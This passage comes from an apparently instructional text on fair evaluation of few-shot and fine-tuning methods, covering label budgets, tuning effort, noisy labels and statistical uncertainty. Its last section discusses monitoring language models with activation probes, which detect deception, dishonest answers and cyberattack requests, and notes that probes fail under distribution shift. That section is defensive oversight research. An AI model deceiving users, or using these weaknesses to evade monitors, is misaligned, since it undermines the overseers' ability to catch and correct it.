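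More target examples eventually reduce the benefit of the source model. In the airflow study, Pochinapeddi and colleagues calculated how many target examples a network without source training would need to match the fine-tuned one. For new shapes with the same physics, it needed 3.3 times as many when the fine-tuned network had 1,000 examples, but only 1.4 times as many when it had 10,000. With all 36,412 examples, the two networks had almost the same error, 0.0262 and 0.0266.

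## Counting labels and tuning effort fairly

A specialised method can beat fine-tuning because it had more labelled data or because its developers tuned its settings more carefully. Neither advantage comes from the method itself, so a fair comparison must give both methods the same amount of labelled data and tuning effort.

One way to compare methods fairly is to give them an *equal label budget* that counts both training and validation labels. Each method should be free to divide its budget between the two. Labels in the final test set don't count, as long as nobody uses them to make a choice.

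The other condition is *equal tuning effort*. Researchers should try about as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, over equally sensible ranges, and choose between them in the same way. Suppose a method's accuracy is normally distributed across settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 random settings will on average be 5.6 points better than a single random one. Researchers who try 20 settings for their own method and one for the baseline can therefore expect to report a gain of about that size even if the two methods are equally good.

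### Fifty labels against 550

Suppose a hospital has labelled 50 scans from a new scanner and wants to fine-tune its model on them. One of the two learning rates it is considering would give 80% accuracy and the other 70%. To find out which is better, it trains with each on 40 scans and compares the results on the other 10. A rival method trains on all 50 scans and uses another 500 labelled scans to choose its settings. A results table might list both as 50-label methods, although the second uses 550 labels.

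On ten scans, accuracy moves in steps of ten percentage points, so the two learning rates often tie or come out in the wrong order. If the hospital breaks ties at random, it picks the better rate only 69% of the time. With 500 scans, it almost always picks the better one.

| | Training labels | Labels for choosing settings | Budget | Chance of the right choice | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
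| Hospital, one split | 40 | 10 | 50 | 69% | 76.9% |
| Hospital, five rotating splits | 40 at a time, then 50 | All 50, ten at a time | 50 | 88% | 78.8% |
| Rival | 50 | 500 | 550 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% |

These figures assume that the rival has the same two settings with the same accuracies, that its ten extra training scans don't help, and that the two settings make errors independently. The rival's 3.1-point lead over the single split therefore comes entirely from its validation labels.

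The second row shows that the hospital can close more than half of this gap without labelling any more scans. It divides the 50 scans into five groups of ten. For each learning rate, it trains on four groups and predicts the fifth, repeating this until it has predicted every group. It then compares the learning rates on all 50 predictions and retrains with the better one on all 50 scans. If the hospital really had 550 labelled scans, a fair comparison would also let it train on most of them.

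### Methods said to need only noisy labels

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough demonstration of a hidden label budget. It studies language tasks under *weakly supervised learning*, in which simple rules or other cheap sources label the training data. One rule, for example, marks a film review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Such labels are often wrong. On the study's six classification datasets, a majority vote of the rules was right for 55% to 81% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

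Specialised methods try to learn from these labels without copying their mistakes. BOND and COSINE train a model partly on its own predictions. L2R gives each noisy example a weight, and MLC corrects the noisy labels with a second model. Zhu and colleagues tested all four, along with ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy labels. They used eight English datasets covering news topics, reviews, question types, relations between things mentioned in a text, and the names of people and places. Every method started from the language model RoBERTa-base, and they ran each experiment five times.

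Methods that appear to need only noisy labels for training also use clean ones. The standard benchmark supplies a validation set with clean labels, from about 200 examples to 12,000 depending on the dataset. Developers use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and L2R and MLC can't run without it.

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean validation labels alone, without the noisy data, using the same settings for every dataset and no early stopping. This beat all the specialised methods in all but one case, even though those methods also had the noisy data and had their settings tuned on the clean labels.

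They then took the clean labels away. In one version, the rules that had labelled the training data also labelled the validation set. In another, there was no validation set, and they picked five sets of settings at random. To judge the results, they calculated each method's gain over the rules' own labels,

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{rules}}}{P_{\text{rules}}},$$

where $P$ is accuracy or a similar score. With clean validation labels, every method had a clear gain. With noisy ones, the methods did barely better than the rules, and choosing settings this way was no better than choosing them at random.

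Further experiments suggest that this happens because RoBERTa, when trained on noisy labels, often learns sensible patterns first and the rules' mistakes later. If training stops in time, its predictions can therefore be more accurate than its training labels. Clean validation labels show when accuracy begins to fall, whereas a model scored on noisy ones gets credit for copying the mistakes.

The methods' scores usually stopped improving much at about 30 clean labels per class, or about 200 clean sentences for the two named-entity datasets. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small clean sets. COSINE used these sets for validation, while the simple methods trained on them. The simple methods were full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient versions, including LoRA and adapters, which are small added modules.

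With ten clean labels per class, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On the fourth, which covers news topics, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 labels per class, but adapters had overtaken COSINE. On the two relation datasets, 10 to 20 labels per class were often enough for simple training to catch up. Simple training was ahead after 50 sentences on one dataset of names and 400 on the other. COSINE won with fewer than five clean labels per class, but the smallest sets that Zhu and colleagues describe had five, so there is little evidence for this result.

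Parameter-efficient training did best in several of these comparisons, so the results are stronger evidence for training on clean labels in general than for updating every parameter. The simple methods also used none of the noisy data. The study's last baseline, which fine-tunes all parameters on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones, is closer to vanilla fine-tuning. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu and colleagues gave COSINE and L2R the same extra training on the clean labels.

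After this step, the simple baseline matched or beat both specialised methods, and their advantage mostly disappeared even with five clean labels per class. The baseline was also quicker. On the news dataset, training on the noisy labels took 0.2 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.6 with COSINE and 2.0 with L2R. Training on the clean labels last usually worked better than mixing them with the noisy ones, even when clean labels made up half of every batch.

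The noisy data lost most of their value as clean labels accumulated. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 sentences, adding the noisy stage improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Accuracy also depended on which examples had clean labels. It was highest when about half of the clean labels agreed with the noisy ones, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did, because labels that agree can't correct the rules' mistakes.

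The study is limited to English, which has strong pretrained models, and most of the noisy labels in its eight datasets come from simple rules. Zhu and colleagues also point out that someone who knows how often the rules are wrong might be able to choose some settings without clean labels.

### Noisy labels as a distribution shift

Write $\hat y$ for a noisy label and $y$ for the correct one. The noisy data are the source and the clean data are the target, with

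$$P_{\text{source}}(x) = P_{\text{target}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{source}}(\hat y \mid x) \ne P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x).$$

This is an output-level shift, like a milder version of CIFAR-Flip. In both, the inputs contain no information about the shift, so clean labels are especially valuable.

The analogy has limits. Most noisy labels in these datasets are correct, and a pretrained model can correct some of the others by itself, which is impossible in CIFAR-Flip. The inputs never change, so the experiments don't show how a model handles images from a new scanner or region. Nobody wants a model to keep reproducing the rules' mistakes, but a hospital may want its model to keep working on the old scanner. The general lesson about validation labels applies to other shifts, but the figure of ten labels per class may not. This leaves open whether to buy many cheap labels or a few good ones, a question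 that also arises in the oversight of language models.

### Baselines with poorly chosen settings

Two studies with the same label budget can still treat the baseline unfairly. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tested eight published approaches to learning from small image datasets against ordinary training. The six datasets included birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting, and most had 50 training images per class. All networks started from random weights, so the study is evidence about how researchers treat baselines, not about fine-tuning.

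For each dataset, every method had the same labelled images and no others. Every method also had the same automatic search over learning rate, weight decay and batch size, plus any settings specific to the method. The search tried 100 or 250 combinations, training on about 60% of the labelled images and comparing results on the other 40%. Each method was then retrained with its best settings on all the labelled images, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

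Ordinary training came second, with an average of 67.9%. Harmonic networks, which build their image filters from a fixed set of wave patterns, came first with 68.7%, and the third-best method scored 64.9%.

Brigato and colleagues also compared their results with published results from similar experiments. Their tuned baseline was 6 to 19 points better than the published baselines, while their scores for the specialised methods were within about five points of the published scores. These differences allow a rough estimate of the published gains.

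| Lead over ordinary training (points) | As first published | With equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks, CIFAR-10 | About +8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic networks, CIFAR-10 | About +6 | −1.7 |
| Full convolution, ImageNet | About +5 | −8.4 |

All three gains turned into losses. The experiments didn't use exactly the same images. Brigato and colleagues' version of the CIFAR-10 test set leaves out near-copies of training images, which makes it slightly harder. That would lower their baseline's score, so it can't explain why their baseline did so much better.

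With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, tuning only the learning rate and weight decay raised accuracy from about 46% with a common default to about 58% with the best combination. The defaults come from work on large datasets, and small datasets seem to need much stronger weight decay. The best combinations were also close to others that made training fail completely, so a cautious researcher could easily miss them.

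Poor settings also worsen fine-tuning results. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied PET, a method that presents a language task as a sentence with a blank and fine-tunes the model to fill it in. They used 64 labelled examples of RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Across five wordings of the task, PET averaged 67.36% with settings carried over from an earlier language model and 70.42% with settings chosen by hand for the new model.

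Most of the better settings only halved the learning rate and extended training from 250 steps to 300. A new method that beats a baseline with inherited settings by three points might therefore have no real advantage. However, Zheng and colleagues found these settings by trial and don't say that they used only the 64 labels to choose them, so a user with 64 labels might not find them. The wording mattered more than the other settings, and changing it moved accuracy between 61% and 80%.

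On seven language tasks, Zheng and colleagues also compared several ways of splitting 64 labelled examples to choose settings. Four-way cross-validation trains on 48 examples and validates on 16, while their preferred method splits the examples in half at random four times. Splitting in half leaves fewer examples for training, but it ranked the settings more reliably, with a correlation of 0.72 between validation and test rankings, compared with 0.44 for cross-validation.

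This raised the final score only slightly, from 78.7 to 79.0. With 32 labels, cross-validation scored higher (74.6 versus 73.6), although its rankings were again less reliable. Testing on one example at a time was much worse. On one task the correlation was −0.80, so the settings that looked best tended to be the worst. The hospital with 50 scans could use either rotating groups or repeated halves, but should avoid holding out a single scan at a time.

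Equal tuning doesn't always favour the simplest baseline. Zheng and colleagues also applied standard fine-tuning, with a new final layer, to the same models on 32 labelled examples. They searched over its settings too, and standard fine-tuning averaged 60.1, against 79.0 for PET. PET has an advantage because it keeps the model's trained output layer and describes the task in words. But it updates most of the model's parameters with an ordinary loss, so it is closer to standard fine-tuning than to many specialised methods. Other reported gains did shrink. ADAPET, a refinement of PET, beat it by almost four points with one language model but by only 0.01 with a larger one.

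### Choosing settings on the test set

Sometimes the comparison unfairly favours the baseline. Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, compared full fine-tuning with two methods that leave the network frozen, class averages and a linear classifier. They used mini-ImageNet with one to 400 images per class, and chose the batch size, learning rate and length of training for fine-tuning according to accuracy on the test set.

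A user can't choose settings by test accuracy, because that requires the test labels. Choosing this way also makes the test score too high, since some settings do well partly by luck. Here the bias favours fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did best when there were many images per class, and part of that lead may come from choosing settings with the test labels. With few images per class, it did worse than the frozen methods despite this advantage, so the bias can't explain that result.

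The search itself may explain it, because even a search that uses the test labels can't find a setting outside the range searched. Luo, Xu and Xu list one learning rate for each number of images, from 0.1 with one image per class to 0.005 with 400. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* later gave the pretrained layers their own, much lower rate, and fine-tuning then had the highest score for most source models on mini-ImageNet with five images per class. The networks and tasks are not identical, so this is only a likely explanation.

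### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Comparisons can also be unfair because the methods use different models. Several studies found that language models cope better with distribution shift when they learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) than when they are fine-tuned. But most tested in-context learning on very large models and fine-tuning on small ones. One compared in-context learning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million.

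In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven sizes of the OPT model, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave both methods 16 labelled examples and drew ten different sets of examples for each size. The source datasets were RTE and the similar MNLI. The target was HANS, which contains pairs such as "The judge thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude that the second sentence follows from the first.

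| Fine-tuning's lead on HANS (points) | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 350M model against 30B model in context | −9 | −7 |
| Both 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| Both 13B | +11 | +8 |
| Both 30B | −2 | 0 |

The first row reproduces the earlier conclusion, and the next two reverse it. Fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion parameters did slightly better than in-context learning with 30 billion, but fine-tuning no longer did better when both methods used 30 billion. In these results, Mosbach and colleagues chose when to stop fine-tuning by accuracy on the source task, so fine-tuning used no labels from HANS.

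For their main figures, they chose the stopping point by accuracy on the whole HANS evaluation set, which helped smaller models in particular. They recognise that this is unrealistic, because anyone with that many target labels could train on them. They also found that 50 random target examples would have been enough to identify good stopping points for a 13-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on these 50 had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy on the full set during training.

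Although 50 labels is a small number, it is more than three times the 16 used for training. A method that uses both sets has a budget of 16 source labels and 50 target labels, and its natural baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same 50 target examples. All the training labels in this study came from the source, so the study compares the robustness of the two methods and doesn't show which adapts better to HANS.

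The problem persisted after this study. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that used different models or different numbers of examples, and others whose measures of success weren't comparable between the two methods. It explicitly requires equal conditions and comparable measures.

### Spending shifted labels on the choice of settings

Some methods use labelled examples from a shifted distribution openly, but only for choosing settings. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, searched for a way of fine-tuning CLIP that would hold up on new data. They considered nine possible parts of the loss, such as the ordinary classification loss and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The search chose a weight for each part, along with the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. If $\phi$ stands for these twelve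 choices, the aim is to find

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \text{score}\big(\text{model fine-tuned on source data with } \phi,\; D_{\text{val}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{val}}$ contains up to 1,000 labelled examples from a distribution unlike the source.

On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the search consisted of 500 training runs of ten steps each, with every result scored on 1,000 photographs from a shifted validation set. Choi and colleagues then fully fine-tuned the model with the best settings and tested it on a different shifted set. The validation examples therefore stand in for the target data, which is used only for testing.

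A further experiment separates the benefit of the search from the benefit of the shifted labels.

| Score on the shifted iWildCam test set | |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.0 |
| AutoFT, validation photographs like the source | 35.8 |
| AutoFT, shifted validation photographs | 38.3 |

About three quarters of the gain depended on having shifted labels. On CIFAR-10, however, most of the gain came from searching for a better loss. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 93.6% on two near-copies of the dataset, while AutoFT scored 95.1% with 100 source-like validation images and 95.5% with 100 corrupted images. This result makes sense because the near-copies differ so little from the source that source-like images are a good guide to them.

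To test whether choosing settings is a good use of 1,000 shifted labels, a comparison should let the fine-tuning baseline train on the same labels. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this baseline could be strong. But the labels in AutoFT come from a stand-in for the target, and training on them might fit the model too closely to the wrong distribution. Choosing a dozen settings uses much less of the detail in those examples, which could be an advantage when the real target differs from them. Using more than 1,000 didn't help either: the score was 37.2 with 200 validation photographs, 38.3 with 1,000 and 37.8 with 10,000.

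AutoFT also shows that the number of settings tried is a crude measure of tuning effort. With the same computation, a purely random search over the twelve choices produced a model that scored 24.5 on iWildCam, far below ordinary fine-tuning. When a method has many settings, researchers need a good search procedure as well as many trials.

### How recent studies count validation labels

The recent adaptation experiments described earlier handle validation labels differently. In their simulations, Ha and Chen set aside as many target labels for choosing settings as for training. Pochinapeddi and colleagues used about five times as many for validation as for training. AutoAdapt compared its recipes within the group of patients it trained on.

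All three designs can rank methods fairly if every method gets the same validation labels. But a study that reports only its training labels can still mislead users about how much data to collect.

### When nobody can label the target

Developers of source-only methods can reply that their methods shouldn't have to beat target fine-tuning, because they are meant for people who have no target labels and so can't fine-tune on the target, however well that works.

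The reply is sound when target labels can't practically be obtained. A driving system may meet a kind of weather that nobody has recorded, and a medical model may predict outcomes that take years to appear. A company may also supply a model to thousands of sites, where collecting 50 labels from each would be too much work. In these cases, the fair comparison is with other methods that use only source data, including ordinary source training tuned with equal care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this baseline is already hard to beat.

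The reply fails if the developers used labelled target data to choose settings or the stopping point. Their method then has a label budget too, and a user without labels can't reproduce its results. Weakly supervised learning methods, for example, lost nearly all their advantage without clean validation labels. AutoFT is an intermediate case because a user needs labelled examples from some shifted distribution, but not from the target itself.

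The case for avoiding target labels is weaker when labels are merely inconvenient to collect. A hospital about to use a model on patients will usually want to check it on some of its own labelled cases first. If it labels 100 scans for this check, it could fine-tune the model on 50 and test it on the other 50. The smaller test set would make the measured accuracy less precise, so the hospital has to weigh a possibly better model against a less certain estimate of its accuracy.

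## How certain a reported gain is

Two methods given the same labels and tuned equally carefully can still get different scores by chance. A few-shot score depends on which examples are in the support set, which query examples are used for testing, and which datasets the researchers chose. It also depends on the random seed, which sets the training order and the starting weights of any new layer. A published margin of error usually covers only some of this variation.

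### How far chance can move a score

The choice of support set can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched 400 candidate images per class for the support sets that gave trained meta-learners their highest and lowest accuracy. On five-way tasks from CIFAR-100, MAML with five images per class averaged 70.5% with random support sets, 85.2% with the best and 13.9% with the worst, below the 20% expected from guessing. The harmful images mostly looked like ordinary members of their class. However, the search used the query labels, so a random draw would seldom do this badly.

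The random choice of labelled examples can also matter very little. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) redrew each support set five times. The scores had a standard deviation of about one point, and it was no smaller with 50 examples than with one.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured how each of several choices affected the results of fine-tuning the language models BERT and RoBERTa on 1,000 labelled texts. They varied one choice ten times while holding the others constant, then repeated this for 100 combinations of the others. Which texts had labels and how the data were split mattered most across the seven datasets. The order of the examples and the starting weights also mattered on two-class tasks, but generally less on tasks with more classes.

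A different training seed can change a score by more than the margin of error from the test set. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train the same model three times on 59,107 Greek examples, changing only the seed. The model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, while the margin of error from the choice of test questions was ±3.4 points. They calculated that detecting a real difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per method.

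That experiment was not few-shot, but few-shot results can also vary widely between seeds. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts vision-language models to detect objects from a few examples. Its detection scores on one dataset were 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0 across three seeds. The paper advises readers to treat differences below about one point as ties, but that threshold is too low for a dataset where scores vary this much.

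### What an interval over tasks measures

Few-shot studies usually report a 95% interval for their average accuracy over random tasks. If accuracy varies between tasks with standard deviation $s$, the interval over $T$ independent tasks is

$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* gives most of its five-shot averages as ±0.4 points, using 2,000 tasks from each of nine datasets. If ±0.4 is the typical interval for one dataset, then

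$$s = \frac{0.4 \times \sqrt{2{,}000}}{1.96} \approx 9.1 \text{ points}.$$

The paper doesn't explain how it combined the datasets. If it pooled all 18,000 tasks, the standard deviation would be 27 points, which is implausibly large. A later study, *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024), also supports the smaller figure. It repeated part of the experiment with 600 tasks per dataset and reported each interval separately. For logistic regression on CLIP's features, the nine intervals average ±0.62. With 2,000 tasks per dataset, the average would be ±0.34, close to the original paper's ±0.3.

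The average over 2,000 tasks is therefore well measured, but a user has only one task. If a method averages 75% and its scores are roughly normally distributed, it will score below 57% or above 93% on about one task in 20.

Some of this spread comes from the query set, which has only 75 images per task. At 75% accuracy, that alone produces a standard deviation of 5 points. Removing it leaves

$$\sqrt{9.1^2 - 5^2} \approx 7.6 \text{ points},$$

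which comes from differences in the classes and the support images. Agarwal and colleagues report a similar spread of 8.4 points for MAML, with 1,000 query images per task. A user who always has the same classes faces only the part due to the support images, and the published intervals don't reveal how large that part is. Averaging over more tasks would shrink the ±0.4, but the user's own result would be no more predictable.

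This kind of interval is still used, for example in *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026), which calculates it from 100 tasks. Testing one support set on more query images does not replace drawing more support sets. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) avoids this substitution because results that share a support set are not independent, and treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

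### When tasks reuse the same images

Tasks that share images are not independent. The test set of DTD, a texture dataset, has 840 images. A five-way task with five support and 15 query images per class uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. The usual confidence interval shows how much the average would change if researchers drew new tasks from the same 840 images, not how much it would change with new photographs of textures.

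Lafargue and colleagues estimated the second quantity by drawing tasks without reusing any image until the images ran out. DTD has enough images for only eight such tasks. The table shows the intervals for logistic regression on CLIP's features.

| Dataset | Test images | 95% interval, images reused | 95% interval, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
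| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | ±0.87 | ±0.92 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

Across all datasets and methods, the intervals were on average about four times as wide when images were not reused. The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its results are clear. The problem is confined to smaller datasets. Quick Draw has so many images that sampling without reuse yields far more than 600 tasks, which makes the interval narrower.

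### Comparing methods on the same support sets

Much of the variation between tasks affects all methods alike, because a misleading support set or a hard pair of classes tends to lower every score. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by testing both methods on the same tasks and analysing the differences. In this invented example, two methods use the same five support sets:

| Support set | Method A | Method B | Difference |
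|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 71 | 68 | 3 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 4 | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| 5 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Average and 95% interval | 73.0 ± 11.1 | 70.6 ± 10.3 | 2.4 ± 1.4 |

The separate intervals overlap almost completely, yet method A won every time and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The reason is that

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

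so the more closely the two scores rise and fall together, the less their difference varies.

Real methods agree less closely than in this example. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two combinations of source model and adaptation method on Traffic Signs. With that correlation and a standard deviation of 9.1 points for each method, the interval for the difference over 2,000 tasks is ±0.32, whereas two separate intervals of ±0.4 overlap until the gap exceeds 0.8. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* ranked methods by such overlaps, so a paired test might show that some of its apparent ties are real differences.

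Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between combinations of two source models and three adaptation methods. When no images were reused, separate confidence intervals gave a clear winner in 57 comparisons, and paired tests gave one in 94. With the usual intervals, 114 differences had looked significant, but paired tests failed to confirm 12 of them.

The winner changed in one case, on Traffic Signs. Fine-tuning a DINO model significantly beat class averages on CLIP's features under the usual procedure, but did significantly worse in the paired test without image reuse. Lafargue and colleagues attribute this to the difference between one particular dataset and the wider distribution it comes from. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because small classes run out first when images are not reused, so later tasks contain only the larger ones. Average accuracy on Traffic Signs fell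 by six to nine points without reuse, far more than the intervals allow for.

A confidence interval computed over tasks doesn't account for poorly chosen fine-tuning settings. In these paired tests, fine-tuning beat methods that need less compute on the same source model in only four of 36 comparisons and lost in 14, though it ranked first in the earlier study. Averaged over the nine datasets, logistic regression on CLIP's features scored about the same in both studies (82.6% and 83.2%), but fine-tuning CLIP scored 81.9% in one and 90.3% in the other. The fine-tuning settings are the most likely explanation for a gap this large, and Lafargue and colleagues warn that their result depends on them.

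### Small numbers of runs and test examples

Researchers can also pair training runs by giving both methods the same seeds. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends this and tests the differences within pairs by flipping their signs at random, because each difference is as likely to be negative as positive if the methods are equally good.

Du found no significant gains with three seeds, but the test used could not have found any. Three differences have only eight possible patterns of signs. Even if the new method does better with every seed, two of the eight patterns give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25. Du suggests that the test becomes useful with five or more seeds, but the minimum with five is still 0.0625, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

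Someone with one support set and one test set can compare two models' predictions on each test example. Suppose a hospital tests an old model and a new one on 50 scans. On 43 scans, both models are right or both are wrong, so those scans don't help to decide between them. The new model is right on six of the other seven. Its accuracy is ten points higher, but if each model were equally likely to be right when they disagree, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time.

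*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses tests of this kind on fine-tuned language models, with 150 to 198 questions per benchmark. Only five of 72 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 3.6.

The textbook interval for a single accuracy is also unreliable on small test sets. If a model is right on all 50 scans, the textbook interval is 100% ± 0, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval works well for small sets of right-or-wrong results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the textbook interval with fewer than a few hundred examples and recommends a paired Bayesian interval for comparing two models.

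### Reporting the best of several variants

Researchers who try several variants of a method and report the best one will tend to overstate its accuracy, even if they test each variant correctly. Suppose five variants and a baseline all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the test set has 500 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

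If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the five will on average score 1.9 points above its true accuracy. Variants of one method usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. When the correlation between their scores is $\rho$, the expected inflation is approximately

$$c_k\, \sigma \sqrt{1 - \rho},$$

where $c_k$ depends on the number of variants and is 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of five still appears 0.9 points better than the baseline, and the best of ten 1.2 points better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ in place of $c_k$. This suits large numbers of variants, but for five it gives 1.79 and so overstates the inflation by about half.

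Gains of this size are typical in some fields. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from one conference. For image classification, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images. The researchers estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat the next-best method, even without counting any selection between variants. They didn't have the models' predictions, so they used other data to estimate how often two models are right on the same images. By their calculation, supporting a claim of a one-point gain takes a test set at least eight times the median size.

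Language-model leaderboards have the same problem. Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Selection also happens between competitors. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. The median new record in 2025 improved on the previous one by 0.8 points.

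Choosing the best seed can inflate a reported gain just as choosing the best variant can, and *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) notes that the best of many BERT runs can outscore newer models. As with settings chosen on test data, the remedy is to choose the variant or run on one set of tasks and measure it on another set that shares no images with the first.

### Averages that hide reversals

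A single dataset can decide which method has the higher average. In Lafargue and colleagues' results with reused images, logistic regression averaged 82.6% on CLIP's features and 81.9% on DINO's, but DINO was ahead on five of the nine datasets. CLIP's lead came from Aircraft, where it scored 75.8% and DINO scored 59.0%. Without Aircraft, DINO averages 84.7% and CLIP 83.4%.

If the nine datasets were a random sample of those a user might encounter, CLIP's average lead would be 0.7 ± 5.3 points. This range is only a rough guide, because researchers don't choose benchmark datasets at random, but it shows how little the average predicts about a tenth dataset. Running thousands more tasks on the same nine datasets would not improve that prediction.

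Averages over source models can hide losses too. *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification* tested a formula that makes a frozen network's features more even in strength. On mini-ImageNet, the formula raised average accuracy over 11 source models by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy for one of them by 1.6 points. Average gains on other datasets ranged from 0.5 points on chest X-rays to 7.5 on handwritten characters. A user needs the result for a similar dataset and source model as well as the overall average.

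### What the gain is measured against

The gains from this formula are measured against the same frozen features without it, so they don't show whether it beats fine-tuning. The choice of comparison can change the apparent size of a gain tenfold. In the running example, training only the first block gained 30.2 points over the source model but only 2.9 over full fine-tuning. The first figure helps someone decide whether to collect labels and adapt the model at all. Someone who already has the 1,000 labels needs the second, along with an interval for that difference.

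## Few labelled examples in the oversight of language models

People who monitor language models usually have thousands of examples of acceptable behaviour and very few of the behaviour they want to catch. A developer might have millions of ordinary conversations and three confirmed cases in which the model deceived a user. Sometimes examples are plentiful but correct labels are expensive, for instance when only a security expert can tell whether a piece of code is safe. The distribution often shifts too, because a detector trained on staged deception has to work on real deception.

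### Activation probes

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These vectors are the model's *activations*, and an *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes them as input. A simple probe averages the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from one layer and computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{x} + b), \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t,$$

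where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. This is close to last-layer retraining, except that the vectors usually come from a middle layer and the label is something like "deceptive" or "honest". The nearest counterpart to vanilla fine-tuning is to refit the probe on labelled target examples.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New probe designs reduced this problem, though good performance across several kinds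 of shift also required varied training data.

### One to ten positive examples

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) examines how well a probe can work with only a few examples of bad behaviour. One task was to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations. The other was to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. Spam and dishonest answers were the positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets, which had as many negatives as positives, with sets that had the same positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

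With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These figures are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUROC, so the gain might differ for another type.

A simple model explains why the benefit fades. Suppose that a probe uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation, and that individual examples vary around their class average with variance $s^2$. The variance of the estimated difference is then

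$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

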